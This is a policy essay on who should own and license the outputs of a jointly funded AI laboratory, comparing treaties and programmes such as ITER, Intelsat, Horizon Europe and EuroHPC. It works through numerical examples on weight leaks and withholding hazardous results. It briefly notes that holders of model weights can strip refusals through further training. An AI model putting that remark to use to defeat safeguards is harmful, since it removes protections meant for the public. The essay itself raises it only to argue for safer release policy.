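Excluding non-members is also wasteful. If the sixth state is too poor to pay 2, it gets nothing, although access would be worth 5 to it and would cost the members almost nothing to provide. The members could instead sell access to states that don't join. A member that left and bought access would get 4 minus the fee, which is worse than staying as long as the fee is above 1. At a fee of 1.5, the sixth state gains 3.5, the members earn some money, and none of the five has a reason to leave.

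Open release can still work when a state's own benefit from its contribution exceeds what it pays. If a state got 3 from a payment of 2, perhaps because the laboratory trained its engineers and bought from its companies, it would pay regardless of what the others did. Outsiders could then use the results without putting the budget at risk. CERN may be an example. Its members' companies get preference in purchasing and their scientists can work on the machine, while the published results are a by-product available to anyone.

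In the example, a benefit is worth the same to a state however many others share it. That is roughly true of a medical discovery but not of a commercial or military lead. A state that wants to be ahead loses when others catch up, so its government will favour exclusion more strongly than it would in the example. The rest of the world has correspondingly more reason to object.

### The ITER annex

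ITER is an experimental fusion reactor in southern France. Its seven members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear community, which has its own licensing rules. Their founding treaty, the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), combines open science with reserved technology. Article 10 requires the ITER Organization to publish its scientific results or otherwise make them widely available, after a reasonable delay for obtaining patents and similar protection. An annex sets out who owns the intellectual property and who may use it.

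ITER's members contribute components as well as money, and each has a domestic agency that orders parts from companies. Under Article 4.1.1 of the annex, the member, agency or company that generates an invention may own it in every country. The ITER Organization owns what its employees generate, including staff on loan from the members, and normally also what visiting researchers generate in its general programmes.

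The owner then has to share the invention for research. Under Article 4.1.2, a member whose agency or contractor made the invention must grant the other members and the Organization a free, non-exclusive and irrevocable licence to use it in publicly sponsored fusion research. Each member may extend the licence to researchers in its own territory. Article 5.1.2 gives members a similar free licence to use the Organization's own inventions in fusion research, whether or not the research is publicly sponsored.

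Members pay for commercial use. Article 4.1.3 obliges the owner's state to offer the other members a non-exclusive licence for commercial fusion, which they may sublicense to their domestic companies. The terms must be at least as good as those the owner gives any third party, at home or abroad. If a Japanese magnet maker charges a Japanese power company a royalty of 2 percent, Korean firms can't be charged 5 percent. The magnet maker could still charge everyone 5 percent, because the clause sets no ceiling on the price. The Organization licenses its own inventions on similar commercial terms and keeps the royalties for its budget. Outside fusion, the annex only encourages owners to make deals.

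A company from a non-member country can get a licence only under rules that the ITER Council has adopted unanimously, so a single member can block those rules. Joining ITER also takes a unanimous vote, on conditions that the Council sets.

Background IP stays with its owner, but the members' rights to use it depend on whether it is secret. If a supplier builds a patented device into the reactor, and others need the patent to build, operate or repair ITER, the members get a free licence to it for public fusion research. If the device contains a trade secret, the Organization may use the secret free of charge to build and run the reactor, but the owner's state only has to use its best efforts to sell the other members a licence for their own research or supply them with the finished item. For commercial fusion, the state only has to use its best efforts whether or not the background IP is secret.

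Companies take on these duties through their contracts. Under a model contract from Fusion for Energy, which manages the EU's contribution to ITER, the contractor remains the sole owner of its background intellectual property but grants Fusion for Energy a free and irrevocable licence to use it with whatever the contractor delivers. The contractor must also give ITER and its members access to that background on request.

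An AI company that supplied the starting model for a joint facility would be in much the same position as the owner of a trade secret. The facility could train and run the weights. The member states could ask only to buy a licence or the finished item, which in practice would probably mean API access, and many companies could accept that arrangement.

The annex's restriction to fusion is the hardest part to apply to AI. ITER's owners give away research use and sell commercial use within that one narrow field, and they keep everything outside it. A general AI model isn't confined to one field. A university might use the same model for a publicly funded chemistry project and for a start-up company. The drafters would have to define free use by the kind of user, as the Dutch GPT-NL project does, and then enforce that definition. They also can't learn much from how ITER's commercial terms have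 worked, because nobody yet sells fusion power.

### Intelsat's inventions and its customers

Intelsat had a product to sell almost from the start. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia set it up in 1964 to own and manage a global communications satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, lists what members received under the first, interim agreements: satellite service, a return on their capital, the right to run their own ground stations, and free access to all inventions and technical data. Their companies also got contracts in proportion to the members' investment, but only if price and quality were competitive.

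The permanent agreements of 1971 were less generous with inventions. Under Article 17 of the Operating Agreement, which accompanies the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971), Intelsat was to take only the rights its members needed in common, and its contractors kept ownership of their inventions. Where a contract involved significant research, Intelsat could see the resulting inventions without payment and pass them on to its investors and to others within the member states' jurisdiction. These recipients could use the inventions free of charge in Intelsat's satellites and in the ground stations that worked with them. For any other purpose, they had to agree fair and reasonable terms with the owner.

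Even within the system, users had to pay for the contractor's earlier technology. Intelsat could ask for rights in it on fair and reasonable terms, but only if the contractor was free to grant them and others needed them to use the new inventions. The board could depart from some of these rules in exceptional cases, for instance when a contractor had already made a conflicting promise to someone else in good faith. Annex B of the main Agreement, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), made a management contractor responsible for signing licences on Intelsat's behalf, following the board's decisions. The first management contractor was Comsat, a private American company.

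Non-members had no right to Intelsat's inventions, but they could buy its service. Under Article III, Intelsat had to offer satellite capacity to all areas of the world without discrimination, and under Article V it had to charge all users the same rate for the same type of use. A country outside the organisation could apply through an authorised telecommunications body. Members benefited as owners. They invested roughly in proportion to their use of the satellites, and part of what all users paid went to repaying that capital with a return. A comparable AI project would sell API access to everyone at the same price for the same type of use, and reserve the technology and profits for members.

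The arrangement worked well while Intelsat had no serious rival. As Hadshar and MacAskill recount, European governments thought of threatening to build their own system but lacked the technology, and the Soviet alternative, Intersputnik, stayed small. Later, competition from other satellite systems and fibre-optic cables forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries. Under the equal-charge rule, it then had to cut them in poor countries too, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Because of this and the end of the Cold War, the rich members lost interest, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

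The member states kept a claim to some of the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the company took over, which they call their common heritage. According to the *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) from ITSO, the intergovernmental body that remained after the sale, several of these positions have been lost in recent years. Most recently, the responsible national authority asked to cancel the registration four days before a treaty amendment meant to strengthen the members' protection took effect. States that let a company operate what they own together should probably write that protection into the first treaty.

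### What the AI proposals take from these treaties

Hadshar and MacAskill think Intelsat is a useful model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable people at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to be mainly a commercial technology, which makes CERN a poor match. They suggest that a few founding states could have full access to the technology and a larger group of later members could have more limited access. They leave open how to share the benefits and which technologies to hold back, as questions for future work.

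MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026) includes a draft treaty in plain English. The treaty explicitly gives the organisation ownership of all the intellectual property from its work, including the models. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and eight other founders 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, and the remaining 23 percent would be for sale. Releasing a model's weights, or passing intellectual property to a company, would take two thirds of the votes and, in MacAskill's fuller description, also the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block either step but would need support from others to take it.

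The draft reserves less for members than Intelsat did, because it contains nothing like Article 17 and gives them no licence to the organisation's inventions. Members get profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions and the right to buy advanced AI chips. Non-member countries in good standing can buy API access to the models the organisation chooses to offer, and they receive a share of the profits without investing. To stay in good standing, a country must not train very large models without permission or attack members. A country that breaks these rules loses all AI-related trade with members.

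That threat works only if states outside the project cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. In the numerical example, a state that could rent an equally good model from a private company would lose little by staying out, so the members could not ask much of it. MacAskill's plan therefore has the members ban frontier training outside the project, and he counts at least a short-term monopoly among the main benefits of such a project. He calls the note work in progress and says he is almost certainly wrong about the specifics.

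In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the US government, its allies and leading Western companies. His closest precedent is the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with allied money and a private lead contractor. The allies joined in three tiers, which differed in how much a country paid, how much technology it received, whether its firms could bid for subcontracts and how early it got the aircraft. An AI partnership on this pattern would have graded rather than equal membership. The US government would probably make the decisions and have the most access, while the allies could object or leave. Belfield discusses in some detail who would have access to the trained model, but his plan for the partnership has no rule on who would own it.

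Rufo Guerreschi's plan depends most on licence fees. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Global Public Benefit AI Lab* describes a consortium of states and AI companies with at least $15 billion to start. Most of the money would come from project finance, in which investors lend against a project's future income. To secure that income, states and companies would sign licensing agreements in advance. Companies that contributed intellectual property would receive a share of the revenue and permanent access to the lab's core technology. The first seven states and companies to join would also get temporary economic and voting advantages. This is a sensible answer to the problem that the first payer in the example loses money.

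Guerreschi also wants nearly all critical software to be open source, except for dangerous components such as the weights of very powerful models. Most of the income would then have to come from those weights and services built on them. The plan has no clause on who owns the intellectual property that the laboratory licenses, though the laboratory's lenders would surely want one.

The summary of the *Blueprint* leaves the matter open too. It offers CERN and Airbus as precedents, but CERN publishes its results and Airbus manufactures and sells aircraft. A coalition could hardly follow both on licensing. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, sets out a plan for a "CERN for AI" and lists the commercialisation of the project's intellectual property among the details that his definition leaves unspecified.

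### Perfect copies, sublicences and departures

A licence to an ITER magnet design is little use without a specialised factory, but anyone with enough computers can run a copied model. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, the members would also have little legal recourse against a stranger who found the weights online.

Each sublicence adds a place from which the weights can leak. Suppose that each of the five states passes them to 20 companies and laboratories, and that each of these 100 holders has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking them in a given year. The chance of at least one leak is then 63 percent in the first year and 87 percent over two years. With only one holder in each state, it is about 5 percent in the first year. These probabilities are invented, but the number of holders matters a great deal because one leak is enough to turn reserved weights into open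 ones.

The risk of a leak doesn't necessarily destroy the coalition, however. A state that stops paying in the hope of a leak gets 4 if one happens and 0 if not, compared with a sure 3 for staying. Leaving makes sense only if the state thinks a leak is more than 75 percent likely. The leak would also have to come quickly, since an old model is worth much less. Imperfect secrecy can be good enough to keep members paying, though not to keep a dangerous model from people who would misuse it.

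The territorial limits in the ITER annex are another weakness. They suit patents, which are national rights, and physical plants, which stay in one place. But a software company in a member state can sell a model's answers to customers in any country, some of whom may use them for distillation. A foreign company could also open a subsidiary in the member state with the least strict checks and apply as a domestic firm. The drafters could limit sublicences to companies that members own and control, but many large technology companies have shareholders worldwide.

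Under Article 9.2 of the ITER annex, licences remain in force after a member withdraws. That is reasonable in fusion, where the member has paid for the research and can't leave until the treaty has been in force for ten years. If the same rule applied to model weights, a departing state would keep a working model that it could alter as it liked, and the other members would have no practical way to check what it did. They could refuse it later versions, but that would be a strong threat only while models are improving quickly.

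Methods are even harder to hold on to, because people carry them in their heads. Brundage suggests a joint project might divide its technical secrets among separate teams, so that one defector can't take everything. He admits that this would strain the project's culture and might make the project harder for outsiders to trust.

### Handing over weights or selling access

Belfield describes two ways to let member states use a model. The partnership could keep the weights in one place and offer API access to users in every participating country, which lowers the risk of theft and misuse. Or it could transfer the weights securely to licensed bodies in each country, public or private, which would adapt the model and offer API access there. This could be faster and more efficient, since the computing would happen closer to the users.

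Belfield compares the transfer of model weights to an enrichment plant shipping low-enriched uranium to power stations under international inspection, but diverted uranium is easier to detect than copied weights. Inspectors can find out whether uranium is missing by weighing what remains. Copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so an inspector who finds it in place learns very little about whether it has been copied. Belfield does say that someone would need to monitor the licensed bodies for copying and dangerous modifications, but that would require watching their computers continuously.

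API access solves most of the problems with sublicences and departures. The facility can set different prices for members and outsiders, end a sublicence within minutes and cut off a state that leaves. But it brings back the dependence that Martinet and colleagues warn about. If the only data centre is in one country, that country's government can restrict other members' use of the service, even though they helped pay for it. Belfield would put the computers in the United States, with American agencies in charge of security.

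A treaty might not prevent this. Under Article 20 of the ITER Agreement, no member has to transfer technology contrary to its own export controls. Hadshar and MacAskill note that Intelsat struggled to get technical information from military satellite systems because of American arms export rules. An AI model with military uses would be a much more likely target for such controls than a fusion magnet. States that negotiate for access should ask whether the host could lawfully refuse it, and on what grounds.

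MacAskill proposes a compromise in which half the computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder part of them, so that decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders. No single government could then take the model for itself, and members could use it without holding a complete copy. The leaders of every founding state would also have access to kill switches for the data centres, to guard against a takeover by the host, but a member in a dispute could use them to interrupt everyone's service. For most states, some version of this is probably better than holding their own copy of the weights, since a state that can copy them has to accept that the other members can too.

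### The reserved rule and the four outputs

The drug candidate fits a member-only licence best of the four things the hypothetical laboratory has made. Patents are national, so the laboratory can license firms in the five states and refuse others wherever it holds a patent, assuming that a human contributed enough to count as the inventor. But copying the ITER annex would make the drug hard to develop, because the annex entitles every member to a non-exclusive commercial licence, and a company is unlikely to pay for clinical trials if firms in the other four states can sell the same molecule. The treaty would need to allow an exclusive licence, as CERN's policy does, and the members could benefit through royalties or lower prices for their health services. Patients in the sixth state would pay the full price or wait for the patent to expire.

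The laboratory would keep the general model and sell access to it. Public researchers in the five states might use it free, their companies at a moderate price and outsiders at a higher one. This arrangement would give up ITER's free sharing of technology among members. It would be closer to Intelsat's service, but without Intelsat's equal charges. On the numbers above, the laboratory could offer outsiders quite generous terms before any member was tempted to leave.

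The laboratory can't sell access to the training method in the same way, because people have to know the method to use it. If it teaches the method to engineers in five countries, rivals will probably learn it soon. If it keeps the method secret and shares only the resulting models, the members don't get what they paid for, though they still benefit from cheaper models. The ITER treaty might also forbid this secrecy, since a new training method is arguably a scientific result that the organisation would have to publish after a reasonable time.

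The members could keep the tool that finds security flaws and share the repairs. Hospitals in the sixth state run much of the same software as hospitals in the five, and once its maintainers have fixed a flaw, all the hospitals can install the fix. But a member could also keep a flaw secret and let its intelligence service use it against the sixth state or another member. The ITER Agreement restricts its members to peaceful uses of the technology they develop together. A similar promise would be hard to verify here, because a search for flaws looks the same whether the person running it means to repair them or exploit them.

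## The case for leaving ownership with those who make the result

The five states could also pay for the laboratory without owning anything it makes. Each result would belong to the company, university or institute whose people produced it, and the states would keep a right to use it. The EU and the United States already fund most of their university and company research on roughly these terms.

Supporters of this rule argue that someone must turn a discovery into a product, and that the people who made it are usually best placed to do so, because much of what they know never gets into the patent. A company that owns the result can also raise money against it. A government department has no factory or sales staff. If it gives one firm an exclusive licence, the other firms will complain of favouritism, so it tends to offer everyone the same non-exclusive licence, which few want if the product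 still needs heavy investment. The states also don't need to own the result, because a right of use can secure what they want from it, such as a drug for a health ministry.

This argument is strongest when turning a result into a product takes a long time and a lot of money. A drug candidate may need ten years of trials, whereas a trained model can go on sale within months, after the public has paid for the most expensive step. The promise of ownership therefore does less to bring the first version of a model to market. It matters more for later versions and for the routine work of keeping a service running.

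The rule makes a difference only when the maker and the funder are different bodies, as when companies and universities do the work as partners or under contract. Under the ITER annex, the organisation owns what its own employees generate. If an AI facility employs its scientists directly, leaving ownership with the maker means leaving it with the facility and its member states.

### Horizon Europe, step by step

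Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021 to 2027. Articles 38 to 42 of Regulation 2021/695, as currently amended (European Union, 2025), set out what happens to its results. In a hypothetical project, a university, a hospital and an AI company train a model to read X-rays.

Each participant owns the results it generates. The hospital would own the labels its doctors add to the images, and the company would own its new training software. Participants own a result jointly if they generated it together and can't establish who contributed what, or can't separate the contributions in order to protect them. The European Science Foundation's *Guidelines for addressing intellectual property challenges* (2025) describe joint ownership in the same way. All three participants helped to make the model, and a model's weights would usually meet these conditions for joint ownership.

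Joint owners must agree in writing on how they will exercise their rights. Unless they agree otherwise, each may grant non-exclusive licences to outsiders, provided it gives the others advance notice and fair compensation. A hospital that co-owns a model with an AI company could therefore license it to the company's main competitor. The company would presumably want to settle this before training starts.

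Each partner also has the right to use the others' results free of charge during the project where it needs them for its own tasks. The same goes for background IP, unless the partners agreed on a fee before they signed or declared a restriction on it. To exploit its own results, a partner can get access to what it needs from the others on "fair and reasonable conditions", which usually means paying. It must ask within a year of the project's end unless the partners choose another deadline. A partner that leaves early still has to grant access.

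Participants that received EU money must make their best efforts to exploit the results they own, or find someone else who will. If a result is still unexploited after a period fixed in the grant agreement, they keep ownership but must advertise the result on an online platform, unless the funder waives this requirement.

Participants must also make their results public as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and their legitimate interests. Scientific papers must be open access. Research data should generally be open, but a participant can keep data closed for reasons that include commercial exploitation and trade secrets. These rules don't mention model weights. Whether or not weights count as research data, a company could probably rely on the commercial exception to keep them closed. Before publishing, each participant must notify the others, who can object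 if they show that publication would significantly harm their results or background.

An owner may sell its result, but the buyer takes on the same obligations. It may also grant an exclusive licence if the other partners concerned waive their access rights. Where justified, the grant agreement lets the Commission or another funding body object to a transfer or exclusive licence if the recipient is established in a non-EU country that hasn't joined the programme and the deal is against the EU's interests. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual scientists, explains in *Managing Intellectual Property* that host institutions must report such deals in advance and in detail.

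This power has gaps that matter for AI. It doesn't cover non-exclusive licences, so an owner could use one to give a foreign company a copy of the weights. It also depends on where the recipient is established, so an American company's Irish subsidiary would count as European. And the article has no provision for a foreign takeover of the owner.

The public gets the narrowest of these rights. EU institutions may use the results free of charge for their policies and programmes, but only for non-commercial and non-competitive purposes. National authorities get a similar right only in projects on civil security. Neither right extends to background IP. That restriction is harmless for most inventions, but if the company built the X-ray model by adapting its own earlier model, the new model's weights contain background IP. The Commission could then need the company's permission to run the model,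 even with a free licence to the result.

### What the next programme would change

The rules for 2028 to 2034 are under negotiation. ERA-LEARN's *Horizon Europe 2028-34 (FP10)*, a page from a support service for European research partnerships, expects the EU to adopt them before the end of 2027. The member states' text of June 2026, in the Council of the European Union's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026), keeps the current rule that participants own the results they generate. Joint ownership would also work as it does now.

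Most of the other rules would become shorter and move into the documents for each call or grant. The detailed article on access rights would shrink to a duty to grant access where partners need it, and the explicit right to object to foreign transfers would disappear. Instead, a call or grant could attach conditions to a transfer "in duly justified cases". The Commission's proposal of July 2025, as the Council of the European Union circulated it, had allowed such conditions without that qualification, so the member states have narrowed the power a little. A funder could still set a strict rule for an AI project, but it would have to write that rule into the call or grant.

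National governments could get free access to results for their own policies in any field, if the call or grant provides for it. The member states also added a result's relevance to security as a reason to protect it.

The strongest public rights in the draft apply when a public body buys research from companies, which EU law calls pre-commercial procurement. The contractor owns the results, but the buyer can use them free of charge and let its other contractors use them on its behalf. If the contractor can't meet demand in an emergency, the buyer can have third parties licensed on fair terms. A contractor that doesn't bring its results to market in time, or abuses them against the public interest, may have to transfer ownership to the buyer. The Commission also wanted the emergency licence to cover excessive dependence on one supplier, but the member states removed that. For AI, covering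 dependence would probably have been more useful than covering emergencies, because a few companies supply most of the best models.

### The European Space Agency

The European Space Agency (ESA) has for decades bought technology while leaving ownership of inventions with the contractors that make them. Its 1975 Convention requires it to publish scientific results after the scientists responsible for an experiment have had first use of them. For inventions made under its contracts, the Convention requires ESA only to secure suitable rights of access, disclosure and use for itself, the states taking part in the programme, and people and organisations in those states.

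Under ESA's standard contract terms, the contractor normally owns what it invents. ESA gets a free licence for its own needs, and the owner can generally charge for other uses. If ESA owns an invention, its member states can use it free for their own purposes.

States accept this partly because ESA spreads its contracts among them roughly in line with what they pay, so each can expect its own firms to own some of the results. It might be harder for an AI facility to spread contracts this way, because many European firms can build part of a satellite but very few can train a leading model.

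### Bayh-Dole and the right that agencies didn't use

In the United States, the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let universities, non-profits and small businesses keep the inventions they make with federal money. Later presidential directives extended the policy to large companies. Before the Act, federal agencies followed different rules and often took ownership themselves. Supporters of the Act often pointed out that the government held about 28,000 patents and had licensed fewer than 5 percent of them. The figure makes their case look stronger than it is, because many of those patents came from defence contractors who could have kept the rights but hadn't wanted them.

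The owner has to report the invention, apply for a patent and try to bring the invention into use. If it grants an exclusive licence to sell in the United States, the licensee must normally manufacture the product substantially there. The government keeps a free, non-exclusive licence to use the invention or have others use it on its behalf.

The government also has a "march-in" right, which lets the funding agency require the owner to license the invention to someone else on reasonable terms, or grant the licence itself if the owner refuses. The agency can use this right on four grounds: the owner isn't taking effective steps to bring the invention into use, health or safety needs are going unmet, the owner isn't meeting federal requirements for public use, or a licensee has broken the rule on American manufacturing.

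No agency used this right in the Act's first four decades. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American public medical research, turned down every petition it received, including several about price. Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug, cost American patients several times what it cost in other rich countries, but in 2023 the NIH refused to act because the drug was widely available. Later that year the Biden administration published draft guidance that would have let agencies take price into account.

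In August 2025 the Commerce Department told Harvard University it was starting the march-in process for the university's federally funded patents. The government was in a much wider dispute with Harvard at the time, so a power that agencies had declined to use against high prices became a way to put pressure on a university. Defenders of march-in rights say the threat alone may make owners behave better, which is hard to test. Either way, states that want such a right for an AI facility should write down who can trigger it and on what evidence, and let the owner appeal to someone outside the dispute.

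Copying Bayh-Dole wouldn't be enough for AI. The Act covers inventions that a patent could protect, and new plant varieties. It would cover the drug candidate and perhaps the training method, but a file of weights probably isn't an invention. Horizon Europe's rules cover more, because they apply to results whether or not the law can protect them.

### Models trained on shared public computers

Europe already has shared public facilities for AI. The EU and participating states jointly buy and run supercomputers through the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU). Its "AI factories" combine some of these machines with support for the people who train models on them. The much larger "gigafactories" are meant for the most advanced models.

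The funders of the AI factories ask for very little in return. EuroHPC JU (2024) opened a call for AI projects to companies and public bodies. Users had to acknowledge the computing time in their publications, submit a report within three months of finishing, and promise not to use the results for military purposes. EuroHPC could publish the report a year after the allocation ended, but it claimed no ownership of the models and no licence to them. Under the EuroHPC JU guidance on AI factories, access is free and users have much the same obligations, plus helping with publicity events.

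Scientists can face a stricter condition. EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems* lets any European organisation apply for computing time for open science, provided it makes the results open access. As with the CERN Convention, it isn't obvious whether "results" includes the weights. A company that trains a model in a Horizon Europe project must also follow the Horizon rules. A start-up that receives only computing time doesn't have to, although the public may have paid for the most expensive thing it needed.

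*Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) sets out the rules for gigafactories in far more detail, but the detail is about the machines. The EU may pay up to 17 percent of the capital cost of a gigafactory's computers, and participating states must at least match that. A consortium, which may be private, pays the rest and the running costs. In return for its money, the EU gets a share of the hardware for at least five years, or a guaranteed amount of computing time. If the computers cost €3 billion, the EU could pay €510 million and the states another €510 million. The EU and the states would each get 17 percent of the computing time, and the consortium would control the remaining 66 percent.

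The article on gigafactories doesn't give the EU or the states a share in models trained there. Public representatives must approve some decisions in advance, including a change in who controls the gigafactory and access for foreign organisations that might threaten the EU's interests, but the release of a model isn't one of them.

The one exception is that the EU may give some of its time free to European projects, chosen by open competition, that develop "open-frontier" models. The developers must make those models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses in Europe. The regulation doesn't specify who owns the models or whether the developers must publish the weights. Publishing them would clearly meet the availability requirement, but generous API access for Europeans might too.

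The EU's current practice leaves ownership almost entirely with whoever makes the result, and the public gets its return in computing time. A state can use that time to train its own model. If it lacks the people to do so, its share of the gigafactory won't give it a right to use anyone else's model.

### CERN and Mistral

On 15 October 2026 CERN announced that it had signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French company that builds large AI models. They want to develop a "Large Physics Model", trained on billions of simulated proton collisions. Physicists now use a chain of specialised programs to work out from detector signals which particles a collision produced. The new model would learn the whole chain. Physicists could also use it to look for unexpected signals and help design detectors.

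CERN's chief information officer, Enrica Porcari, said the partners wanted AI that could "serve the whole physics community and be shared". The announcement gives no terms for ownership, licensing or release. *CERN and Mistral plan an AI foundation model for particle physics* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the partners also disclosed no budget or timetable. Partners usually state their intent before they settle ownership and licensing, so it would be unfair to read much into the omission.

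CERN usually shares its software and Mistral is known for open-weight models, so an open release seems likely. Copyright shouldn't stand in the way, since the training data come from simulations. But CERN's policy also permits exclusive licences, and its duty to publish may not cover a model.

The partners may find it harder to agree on who owns what Mistral learns during the project. According to Constantin, Mistral bought a physics AI start-up earlier in 2026 and has since launched a product for industrial engineers. Methods that improve a model of particle collisions might also improve simulations of the flow of air around a car. It would be reasonable for the partners to release the physics model to everyone and leave those methods with Mistral, but CERN's member states should know that they are agreeing to this.

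### FuturICT's ladder of licences

A funder can set different rules for different results. *FuturICT Flagship Proposal Summary* (Bishop and Helbing, 2012) sets out a graded system for FuturICT, a European project that would have used data and computer models to simulate society. The project was a finalist in an EU competition for ten-year research grants of up to a billion euros, but lost to projects on graphene and the human brain.

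Its partners would at first own whatever they generated. They would then assign each result to one or more of eight levels, which the proposal ranked from most to least open:

| Level | Terms |
|---|---|
| A | Public domain, free for any use |
| B | Free for any use, with credit to the authors |
| C | Free for non-commercial use, with credit |
| D | Open-access academic publication |
| E | Standard contracts for work with outside organisations |
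| F | Joint ownership agreements between participants |
| G | The agreement covering the whole project |
| H | The agreement among the core partners |

The owners' wishes came first, with advice from their own technology transfer offices and a commercial board. The project's strategy board and ethics committee could step in where necessary. Every partner that made something usable had to file a confidential disclosure form, so that the project would have a record of these results. New companies could use inventions from across the project in return for a share of their revenue or, sometimes, a free licence to their own background IP. A foundation would eventually manage the portfolio together with the owners.

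The first three levels of the ladder specify what an outsider may do with a result, but the last four mostly identify the contract that governs it. That contract could be generous or strict, so the order of the levels is less clear than it looks. The plan also left the choice of level largely to owners, who have an obvious reason to pick a lower one for anything valuable.

Still, the upper half would suit an AI facility quite well. It could put a benchmark at level A and a model for researchers at level C, much as GPT-NL charges only its commercial users. A facility that wanted more openness could make level B the default and require owners to justify anything stricter. It would also need a level for results that are dangerous to release, because FuturICT relied only on its ethics committee's advice for those.

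### Does the public pay twice?

Critics of ownership by the maker object that taxpayers fund the research and then pay again, at a monopoly price, for the product. The subsidy lowers the company's costs but probably doesn't lower its price, though supporters sometimes reply that it does. A company with a monopoly charges as much as its customers will pay, regardless of who funded the research.

A better reply is that the second payment mostly buys something the first did not. If the states pay for the discovery of a drug and the company pays for the trials, the drug's price has to cover the trials. The states can also reserve rights when they provide the money, which is when they have the most bargaining power.

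Suppose the five states spent €300 million on finding the drug. A treatment costs €1,000 to make and sells for €10,000. Each year, 20,000 patients in the five states need one. If the funding contract gives the states' health services a 20 percent discount, they save €40 million a year and recover their money in seven and a half years. The company still earns €7,000 on each treatment to put towards its trials. The states could instead take a 5 percent royalty on world sales. If those sales came to €800 million a year, they would receive the same €40 million, but patients everywhere would help pay it.

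Price conditions can also drive companies away. NIH put a reasonable-pricing clause in its research agreements with companies in 1989 and dropped it in 1995 after concluding that it deterred them. Companies may accept a discount or royalty fixed in advance more readily than a promise to charge a "reasonable" price, because they can work out what it will cost.

A bare right of use is worth much less for a model than for a patent. A state with a free patent licence can ask any competent manufacturer to make the product, but even a perpetual free licence to a model is of no use unless the state has the weights and enough computers to run them, or the owner keeps the service going. The contract should therefore specify how much use the state gets, at what price and for how many years, and whether it gets new versions. It should also require a third party to hold a copy of the weights in case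 the owner goes bankrupt or withdraws the service.

### The makers' rule and the four outputs

The drug candidate suits this rule best. If the chemists who steered the search work for a university, the university would own the patent and license it exclusively to a firm that can pay for trials. The states would take the discount or the royalty. They would also want the right to take the patent back if the firm drops the drug. Horizon Europe's current rules don't give them that right.

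The company that supplied the starting model and the laboratory that trained it further would probably own the general model jointly. Under the Horizon default, either could license the weights to outsiders. To limit leaks, one body should hold the weights and sell access, and the contract should fix the states' share of use. If that body is the company, the states have to accept that it will decide what to build next.

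Ownership and science conflict most over the training method. A company that owned the method would keep it secret and could argue that its legitimate interests outweigh the duty to publish. Its partners could ask for access to exploit their own results, but would have to negotiate the terms. Other scientists might get a paper that reports how well the method works but not how to reproduce it.

The company might also own the tool that finds security flaws. It would then have a commercial reason to maintain the tool and sell it to hospitals, but also to sell it to almost anyone else who pays. The EU's right to object wouldn't stop a non-exclusive sale to a foreign intelligence service, though export controls might. A promise not to use results for military purposes, like EuroHPC's, would bind the company but not a criminal who stole a copy.

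## The case for withholding hazardous results

The tool that finds security flaws has caused trouble under every rule discussed so far. Supporters of restricted release want the facility to be able to withhold such a result, or share it only with vetted users, regardless of who owns it or paid for it.

Advocates of withholding hazardous results argue mainly that publication is permanent. A laboratory that wrongly withholds a model can release it a year later, but it can't get the copies back after wrongly releasing one.

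But waiting helps only if the laboratory learns something in the meantime. Suppose a published model would bring benefits of 100 a year for five years, but has a 10 percent chance of also enabling an attack that does 1,500 of harm. Publishing at once is worth 500 − 150 = 350 on average. If a year of testing would show for certain whether the model is dangerous, waiting a year and publishing only if it is safe is worth 0.9 × 400 = 360 on average. Waiting is slightly better, and it stays better as long as the risk is above about 9 percent.

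If the tests catch only half of the dangerous models, waiting is worth 305, so the laboratory should publish at once. But if the attack would cost 10,000, publishing at once loses 500 on average and waiting for the same tests loses 120, so the laboratory shouldn't publish at all. The argument for withholding is therefore strongest for rare, very large harms and weak for moderate harms that the tests would probably miss.

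A facility that wants to keep a hazardous result from criminals may also have to keep it from a member state that has poor security or might use it for its own attacks. States won't like learning this after they have paid for the result, so the treaty should state from the start that payment doesn't guarantee access to every result.

Critics of withholding have good arguments. Officials who review results will get the blame if a hazardous result leaks, but not if a restriction prevents someone from finding a cure, so they will tend to restrict too much. A company can call a result hazardous to keep it from competitors, and a laboratory can do the same to hide a failure. Secrecy also keeps results from people who would use them to develop protections. And if other researchers are close to the same result, withholding it may delay its spread very little.

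### Weights, methods, test results and discoveries

Weights are the easiest output to withhold, because the facility can offer API access instead, which lets it refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who has the weights can remove the model's refusals with a modest amount of extra training. Some outside scientists could still examine the model's internals on the facility's computers.

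A training method is much harder to restrict, because people have to know it to use it. Even the news that the method exists helps rivals, who learn that it is worth looking for.

Keeping test results secret can be dangerous. If a model is good at helping novices grow a pathogen, governments and other developers need to know, but the model's developer has a motive to keep quiet. The developer can usually publish the finding while withholding the questions and the model's successful answers. Withholding the questions also protects the test, because published questions tend to end up in the training data of later models.

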